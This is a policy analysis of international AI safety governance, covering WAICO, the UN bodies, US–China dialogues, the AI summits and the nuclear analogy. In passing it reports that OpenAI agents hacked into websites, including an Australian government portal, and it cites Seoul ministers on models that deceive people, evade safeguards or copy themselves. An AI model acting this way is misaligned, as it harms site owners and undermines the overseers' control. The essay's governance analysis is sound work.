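2. A limit on those systems needs both governments, because neither will hold its own companies back for long while the other's carry on.
3. The United States hasn't joined WAICO, and its president rejects global regulation of AI.
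4. So neither WAICO nor the UN can set binding limits on frontier development.

Donald Trump stated the American position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI is short for "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He didn't mention WAICO or the UN in these remarks, but either would become a global regulator if it wrote binding rules for frontier developers.

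The United States let the General Assembly create the two UN bodies without a vote in August 2025. That is weak evidence of support, since the resolution gave the bodies no power over American companies. Two Americans sit on the UN Scientific Panel, but they serve as individuals and don't commit their government to anything.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion covers only binding limits, one of the five functions of a venue for catastrophic risk. Even American membership wouldn't be enough to produce those limits, because Trump's objection to anything that would "control or stifle" AI applies to a treaty with China as much as to a UN convention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

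### Where analysts looked instead

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Scott Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* for narrow bilateral talks about the most extreme risks. American models had begun to find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to catch up soon, after which people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

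Singer had to explain why new talks would go better than the first official US-China dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. On his account, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Since then, China had invested more in safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese experts could hold the conversation Singer wanted, but weaker evidence that Beijing would send them.

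Singer proposed starting with test methods, such as how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would exclude some details, including the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He also rejected "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

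This is a modest programme, and nothing in it would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Singer didn't mention WAICO or the UN bodies, but he wrote that some measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, must be global, and that the United States and China would have to lay the foundation for them.

In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing that April. Over six days they presented at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. Steven Kelly works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and Mark Beall heads the AI Policy Network. Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had co-written the 2025 commentary that interpreted WAICO as a sign of China's development priorities.

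Beall, Elmgren and Kelly all discussed loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how engineers might oversee systems too complex for people to supervise alone, for example by using layers of monitoring and other AI systems. Kelly presented a method based on intelligence work, in which analysts look for signs of trouble before it becomes a crisis.

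The three concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they didn't report what any Chinese participant said, as is common with private talks, so readers have to take this largely on trust. The trip does show that Americans could raise loss of control on a visit to China that included meetings with officials, about three months before Xi spoke about it at WAIC.

They also argued that if Americans stayed away, their voices would be missing "when the frameworks are being built". The same reasoning would favour sending American observers to WAICO, although they didn't recommend this. They did describe WAIC in July as their next opportunity.

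More than 30 Chinese and American experts met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The discussion was useful preparation for diplomats because *anquan* and "controllable" have so many meanings. The meeting was the 13th in its series, which makes these unofficial talks much more regular than the official ones.

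### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks restarted in 2026:

- May: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a government dialogue on AI, as Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.
- September: The two governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, as United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.
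- 25 September: By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
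- 19 November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed human control of AI.

The promised November round was separate from the Shenzhen summit. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the round for 27 November. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as planned. These reports can't show whether the round took place or what it covered.

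Bessent had described the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had asked for something close to the exchange on testing in May. Abiri wanted the governments to also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump seems unlikely to welcome a discussion of such obligations. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

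The incident channel could matter sooner. Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

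In remarks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The first government would have to convince the second that this wasn't a deliberate attack, and might not itself know what had happened. A hotline therefore helps only if the officials who answer it can get facts quickly from a private company.

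Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they urgently need a hotline. Which officials take part may affect what kind of habit develops. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side of the 2024 dialogue and treated it as risk management. China seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

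Both governments have now assigned their AI safety talks to economic officials. That should reduce the mismatch, but it also puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs, where negotiators would be most tempted to trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety. They don't seem to have done so yet. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead.

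Military AI is the clearest example of a topic that the two powers can discuss but WAICO and the UN bodies can't, because those bodies have civilian mandates. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The public evidence for this agreement comes mainly from Bessent. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

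If Bessent described the understanding correctly, it goes beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 pledge that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a "major" action, and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

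### Which functions need both powers

The table shows what each kind of venue could do if its members wanted to, which is more than any of them does now.

| Function | Does it need both powers? | What US–China talks could add | What WAICO or the UN could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | Only for dangers that both countries' companies discover | Private alerts between the two governments | Warnings for countries that import or download models |
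| Agree tests | No | Methods informed by frontier companies | Tests of open-weight models; common standards for buyers |
| Set limits | Yes, for frontier development | Limits on training or release | Conditions for sale and use in member countries |
| Check compliance | Yes, for those limits, with help from countries that make chips | Mutual inspection | Public reports; wider acceptance of inspectors |
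| Manage crises | When both are involved | Direct contact between leaders, including on military AI | Help for other countries that are affected |

Open-weight models are the best reason to think a forum can do useful work without the United States. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can keep the model out of any country, but laboratories in Brazil or Kenya can test it without asking the developer for access. If they found it gave real help with cyberattacks, they could warn every WAICO member and publish advice on defence. Because China belongs to WAICO, members could also ask Beijing to make Chinese developers run the same tests before releasing their next models.

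The United States wouldn't have to agree to any of this, but the benefit would be limited. Such tests would reveal little about a closed American model, and people would already have copied the open model by the time an outside laboratory found the danger.

Smaller states can also report incidents. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Countries in that position may learn about an incident because they are its victims, and they can publish what happened even if the developer would rather stay quiet. Enough of these reports would help other governments recognize a pattern and put pressure on the company.

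A few smaller states can offer more than information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead negotiations on a ban on AI training above a strict threshold. Governments would check compliance by monitoring the production and use of advanced chips. The two powers couldn't easily do this alone, because the supply chain runs through other countries. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. American pressure already prevents ASML from selling its newest machines to China, according to United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*.

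The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in November 2026 supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN in it. The statement shows that an American ally with real influence over chips will discuss military AI governance with Beijing, but it doesn't limit anyone's weapons.

The second step of the argument therefore needs correcting, because both powers are necessary for limits on frontier development but probably aren't sufficient if the limits depend on tracking chips.

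### The case for and against including everyone

Misuse is the best argument for universal membership. A terrorist group needs only one poorly guarded laboratory, so if a safety measure covers only 20 countries, the group can look for a laboratory elsewhere. Singer's example of laboratory security shows why an analyst can favour talks between two governments and still want global measures. Universal forums also make it easier for a government to accept rules it would resent if two rivals had written them alone.

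The objections are mostly about secrecy and speed. A government won't share the details of a dangerous AI capability with 192 others. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their votes make a limit more legitimate but add little practical control. A forum that waits for everyone to agree will usually act too late in an emergency. Universal membership therefore suits public incident reports and minimum standards much better than confidential alerts.

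Bilateral talks have a different weakness, which is that they depend heavily on two people. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would avoid trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments had held talks in 2024 under Biden, but had to begin again under Trump. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and an AI dialogue held within the trade talks could suffer if the truce collapses.

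WAICO and the UN bodies should survive a change of president more easily because neither depends on one relationship, which is an advantage for slow work such as standards. But an organization's permanence matters little if its members never use it for safety, and WAICO itself depends on a single government, China's.

### Do the channels compete?

China presents working through the UN and talking to the United States as compatible. Guo said in September 2026 that China values the UN's central role and is ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. The topics of CISS's podcast episode on WAICO, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), included practical US–China cooperation under the new organization.

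Most of the frontier-risk analysts who discussed the United States and China treated bilateral and global talks as successive steps. Singer wanted the two countries to do the preparatory work for a global conversation. The proposed agreement on superintelligence also begins with research on verification, coalition building and better communication, so that neither side mistakes rapid AI progress for preparations to attack. The two countries then lead negotiations toward a formal international agreement. A wider forum can therefore be useful even to analysts who want strict limits on development, though mainly after the United States and China have agreed on something.

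Other analysts come closer to treating the venues as rivals. Kendra Schaefer called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States, but she was writing about influence rather than catastrophic risk. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred a UN-centred system to rules made by a few countries, although their plan for senior leaders to discuss the gravest risks would allow talks between two governments.

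The network of AI safety institutes, which China did not help to found, is another option. It can do technical work that a summit can't. The US–China dialogue can involve Chinese developers whom the network doesn't reach. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, so it could propose the same test methods in each.

The channels do compete for people, because few officials in any government understand frontier models well. A ministry that sends its only specialist to Shanghai can't send the same person to Geneva that week. Governments could save some effort by reusing technical work. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of a serious incident, they could publish it and let WAICO or the Global Dialogue adopt it, while keeping incident alerts private.

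## Does development work crowd out safety work or help it?

WAICO or the Global Dialogue could adopt such a definition only if members made time for it alongside requests for training, models and computing power. The AI summits held since 2023 show how quickly a forum can stop discussing catastrophe. But rich countries seem to have caused much of that change, and the most detailed safety text came from a summit that also covered development. Development work probably helps safety most when countries get technology in return for accepting safety duties, as they do under the nuclear inspection system. WAICO's published plans include no such exchange.

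### How development work could crowd out safety

The simplest constraint is time. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Lucia Velasco, a researcher affiliated with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *The AI Summit Series* that senior representatives can't engage deeply with several workstreams at one meeting, so they either give each one little attention or neglect some subjects. Velasco added that ministers and chief executives have many AI meetings to choose from and will skip one without a clear purpose. A forum can therefore keep safety on its agenda and still lose the attendees who could act on it.

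*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four themes for the first Global Dialogue. One was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and another combined human oversight with human rights. That is a fair share for a general forum, but "safe" AI also covers unreliable chatbots and harm to children, so loss of control probably got far less than a quarter of the time.

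Deciding by consensus creates a different problem, because each government can ask for its own topics and object to others'. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* noted that most developing countries worry more about access to AI than about catastrophe. Before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Rich countries have other priorities too, and Tanner and colleagues reported that the American speaker in Geneva emphasized adoption and economic growth.

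Funding could also favor development work over safety work. Training courses are easy to fund because a donor can count the graduates, while a testing group may spend a year finding nothing, or find something that embarrasses the donor. WAICO has published no budget, so this is only a prediction. Experts' time is also limited. In a small example from the UN Scientific Panel, members who write its planned briefs on subjects such as child safety will have less time to work on loss of control.

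A government that dislikes binding rules can also use a weak forum as an excuse not to create a stronger one. In Paris, governments promised to align existing efforts and avoid duplication, which gives any of them an argument against a new safety body. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance, since the United States endorsed the 2026 summit declaration in New Delhi. This evidence is indirect, because in neither case did a government block a particular safety proposal by pointing to another forum.

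### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are the closest test of whether development work dilutes safety work, because they began with catastrophic risk and then took on other subjects. The table compares four texts: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

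| Summit | On catastrophic risk | On development | Governments behind the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control | Support for capacity building and the Sustainable Development Goals | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight; plans for risk thresholds | A separate section on inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
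| Paris, February 2025 | Earlier voluntary safety commitments "noted"; the only specific risk is to information integrity | First on the list of priorities | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No specific danger; a reference to "potential security aspects" | Most of the text | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US and China |

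CEPA's *AI Summitry*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, pointed out that the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

At Seoul, ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections and promised to work with developing countries on research and training, but they also wrote about catastrophic risk in more detail than governments had at Bletchley. They described models that might deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all supported this text, so a forum with developing countries and a development agenda can issue a strong warning. China's absence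 may have made agreement easier, though China had accepted the more general warning at Bletchley.

The Seoul ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't mention these thresholds. Their absence matters more than the missing words, because governments could use an agreed threshold to determine when a developer had to act.

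In Paris, the safety passage became weaker during drafting. MLex, a regulatory news service, saw an early version in which governments committed to "clear monitoring" of progress on the earlier voluntary commitments. In the final version, they only noted those commitments. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, noting something in diplomatic language is just short of ignoring it. The final version also dropped a reference to the network of AI safety institutes.

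*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States insisted the summit's statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. Developing countries therefore weren't the obvious cause of existential risk being left out. The final statement still discusses AI's energy use and the planned UN bodies, so the signatories seem to have cared less about keeping existential risk than those two subjects. The United States and Britain didn't sign, and CEPA reported that their complaints included too little attention to security.

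France also had its own reasons for shifting the Paris summit's focus away from catastrophic risk. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described the summit as a successful fundraiser for President Emmanuel Macron, and CEPA noted a French investment commitment of €109 billion. Investment in rich countries therefore drew attention away from catastrophic risk at least as much as help for poor countries did. The summit is good evidence that a host can redirect a forum, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of WAICO's training programmes.

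The New Delhi summit is a closer comparison. One of India's main goals was wider access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South. Abhishek Singh, a lead organizer, told Transformer that frontier safety remained "on the table", but that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" because the worst hadn't happened. Leading AI companies had made safety-testing commitments in Seoul. In New Delhi, one of the two voluntary commitments for companies was to help produce evidence on how people use AI and its effects on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

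Some safety researchers thought the summit's seven themes might dilute the work begun at Bletchley. One was Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organizes international discussions. But Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South, and Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa agreed. Their criticism matters because limits and inspections will eventually need support from countries that had no part in writing them.

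Holding separate discussions is one way to include those countries without losing focus. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) renewed an earlier proposal for two tracks, a smaller one on frontier AI and a broader one on other uses. They also asked for a more durable secretariat and technical meetings between summits, so that frontier work wouldn't depend on each host's interests. The paper's 14 contributors include Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel.

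WAICO's Council could copy this design by creating a small working group on dangerous models. That would protect specialists' time. But WAICO couldn't fill the group from its own members, because China is the only one with companies near the frontier.

An unnamed expert on international governance gave Transformer a more modest reason to keep a diluted forum: governments will be glad to have a regular meeting if something terrible happens. A standing organization in Shanghai could serve the same purpose for its members. Such an organization would be much more useful if officials had already agreed on what to measure and whom to call, but diluted forums tend to postpone that work.

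### How development work could help safety

A country that can't test a model has to trust the company selling it. Capacity building can give countries the ability to test, and some development events already cover testing. Tanner and colleagues reported that the AI for Good summit in Geneva held a workshop on benchmarks in July 2026, and that CAICT, the Chinese standards think tank, started an initiative there to pool evaluation skills and resources. The New Delhi summit produced the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice. Adams and several partner organizations also planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety at the New Delhi summit.

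WAICO could use existing Chinese tools for its courses. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, singled out OpenCompass, a testing platform from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers hundreds of benchmarks and works on open and proprietary models. He noted that the laboratory builds its own frontier models, so it may be judging its competitors. There is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Trainees could learn sound methods from the laboratory, but they would still need a way to check its results.

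If more countries had the skills to test AI systems, they could also find failures that the main developers miss. A safeguard that works in English or Chinese may fail in Swahili, and a Kenyan laboratory is well placed to detect the failure. The Seoul ministers similarly asked for test methods that account for linguistic diversity.

More computing power might also help safety. Several people in China told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety, and that American export restrictions therefore make the problem worse. A company with too few chips might well use them for training rather than testing. But Chinese companies also want the restrictions lifted for commercial reasons, and nothing would oblige them to use extra chips for safety. A donor could address this by reserving computing time for safety tests.

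Open-weight models probably offer WAICO its best opportunity. Veronika Blablová argued in the CEIAS collection that WAICO could spread stricter testing of Chinese models. Participants in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues thought China had so far built capacity more through open-model releases than through diplomatic commitments. If they are right, changing what Chinese developers test before release would affect more people than WAICO's 5,000 training places. Members could jointly request standard test results, which a single small customer would struggle to get.

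Development work can help incident reporting because governments can report only what their staff notice. Training a national cybersecurity team therefore also improves the warnings other countries receive. Reports also have to be comparable. New York and California have coordinated on how to define AI incidents, and participants in one discussion warned that incompatible reporting methods would make it hard to assess events across jurisdictions. WAICO could teach a common reporting format in courses it already plans to run, which would cost very little.

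### The nuclear bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how one organization can both spread a technology and restrain it. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), governments founded it in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and limit military use, and verifying that states don't build nuclear weapons became one of its main purposes. Its inspectors report to a 35-member board, which has 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but the board can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

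According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), states accept nuclear safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Development work therefore gives governments a reason to let inspectors in. WAICO would need to give its members a similar reason to accept safety duties.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposed an International AI Agency that would promote research, access and benefit-sharing and also write and monitor safeguards. It would grow in steps, from tests of frontier models to monitoring and then trial audits of data centres. A separate agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI.

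| | IAEA | Belfield's proposed agency | WAICO, from published summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members gain | Civilian nuclear technology | Advanced chips, research and shared benefits | Training, technology and common standards |
| What they accept in return | Inspections | Certified regulation, monitoring and audits | No specific safety duty |
| Who could withhold the benefit | Countries that supply nuclear technology | Countries that control the chip supply | Mainly China |

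Belfield chose chips because few companies can make them. The controlled nuclear goods he looked at have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The United States and its partners hold most of the leverage this scarcity creates, so WAICO couldn't offer the same deal. Belfield also expected the AI summits to help write the safeguards. His paper is dated September 2024, when that looked reasonable, but after the Paris and New Delhi summits, the work would need another forum.

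China could still trade access for safeguards on a smaller scale, for example by making subsidized computing power depend on a country's safety rules. It couldn't do this with open-weight models, because anyone can download them without accepting any obligations. That might change for the most capable systems, since Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models, according to Graylin and colleagues. Restrictions would give Beijing something to exchange for safeguards, although WAICO members might see them as a betrayal of its promise of open and non-discriminatory access.

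The bargain would also put the duties mainly on customers, just as nuclear inspections mainly constrain countries that don't have weapons. But in AI, the greatest danger of loss of control comes from the companies supplying the technology. A deal between China and its customers could make customers guard models more carefully, which would help against misuse, but it wouldn't restrain Chinese developers unless members also asked China to accept duties in return.

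Critics of the nuclear analogy make the more basic objection that inspectors can measure nuclear material, but a model's abilities have no comparable physical form. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" that doesn't solve this problem would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. The objection is very strong against an agency that certifies models as safe, but weaker against Belfield's plan, because inspectors could count chips and data centres. He accepted, though, that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important.

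Governments also disagree about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the objection that AI has prompted no unified reaction like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. It describes an alternative in which several overlapping institutions share the work, borrowing from climate science, aviation and nuclear oversight. The current mix of summits, UN bodies and WAICO already looks a little like this, but none of them carries out inspections.

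Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become a contest between states, because each definition favours some country's companies and institutions. The American emphasis on frontier models, for example, makes American companies essential partners in controlling the danger. Dong therefore preferred several competing governance models to one global framework. Competition could improve test methods, since countries can copy whatever works. But it would be a poor way to set limits, because a developer could move to the country with the loosest rules.

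Poorer countries have another reason to be careful about copying the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that the Global South could end up with verification systems that it can use but can't govern, and that industry could capture the institution. WAICO partly answers the first concern by giving developing countries votes, but those votes will give them little control if they rely on Chinese specialists to interpret the test results.

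### Graylin's case for taking part

In his contribution to Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin judged that China intends WAICO as a rival to the UN track, but that the substance of its work complements that track. He concluded that other countries should take part.

He can hold both views because a government may pay for useful training in order to gain influence. The evidence about the substance of WAICO's plans is better than the evidence about intent, since anyone can compare the plans with the proposed Global Fund for AI, while intent has to be inferred. But WAICO and the UN fund could work together well on computing power for hospitals and still never test a dangerous model.

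Graylin proposed three low-cost ways to take part:

- A government could seek observer status, which WAICO's agreement allows.
- Its specialists could join technical work on evaluation standards.
- WAICO's programmes could connect with the UN fund so that the two don't build incompatible systems.

Work on evaluation standards would do the most for safety, because specialists from other countries would be present when Chinese officials decide which tests a model has to pass. Graylin also heard support in Shanghai for an international, IAEA-style evaluation standard. But he didn't report that the people he spoke to would accept inspections, which provide most of the restraint in the nuclear system.

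Observer status would be easier to arrange, and an observer could learn what members want and report back, but this might achieve little if the useful discussions took place in closed working groups. A link to the UN fund could help more if the fund's donors made some of the money depend on safety testing. Graylin didn't propose that condition, but it would bring a small part of the nuclear bargain into AI.

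### The cost in legitimacy

The main objection to engagement is that it could help China make its own standards look international. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, criticized Serbia for lending early legitimacy to an organization that he thinks exists to normalize Beijing's approach. He argued that WAICO can succeed without replacing other forums, because members can learn that approach in Shanghai and then promote it in more influential forums. Caster considered China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, but thought that dismissing it would seriously harm Europe.

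Caster was writing about human rights and membership, not Graylin's proposals, but his argument also applies to them, especially to shared evaluation standards. A respected foreign laboratory that puts its name on a WAICO test gives the organization much more prestige than a foreign diplomat who attends as an observer. That test might check whether a model gives politically banned answers as well as whether it helps with cyberattacks. Other governments could then present censorship as part of international good practice on safety.

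Graylin anticipated this objection, though he didn't mention Caster. He accepted that WAICO could embed Chinese standards "under multilateral cover", and that China's focus on information control could legitimize rules the United States opposes. He thought these sceptics were right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check the other. He argued that a shared vocabulary for incidents and a jointly recognized set of tests would both qualify without requiring trust, but he didn't include observer status among his examples.

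This is a good answer to people who reject cooperation only because Beijing would benefit. It is a weaker answer to Caster, who worries about what third countries will come to accept as normal, because a test can be verifiable and still measure obedience to censors. Foreign laboratories could reduce this danger by working only on tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and publishing them separately from any content rules. Graylin thought cooperation on these subjects might be more viable than work on loss of control. Chinese officials might insist on combining the tests with content rules, but the laboratories could then refuse to sign.

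Graylin thought the more fundamental problem was that Washington lacks the officials to carry out such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it. Britain could try first, because it has its own testing institute and has already held government talks on AI with China. British testers could help write a standard for open-weight models without waiting for the United States, but American companies would not have to use it.
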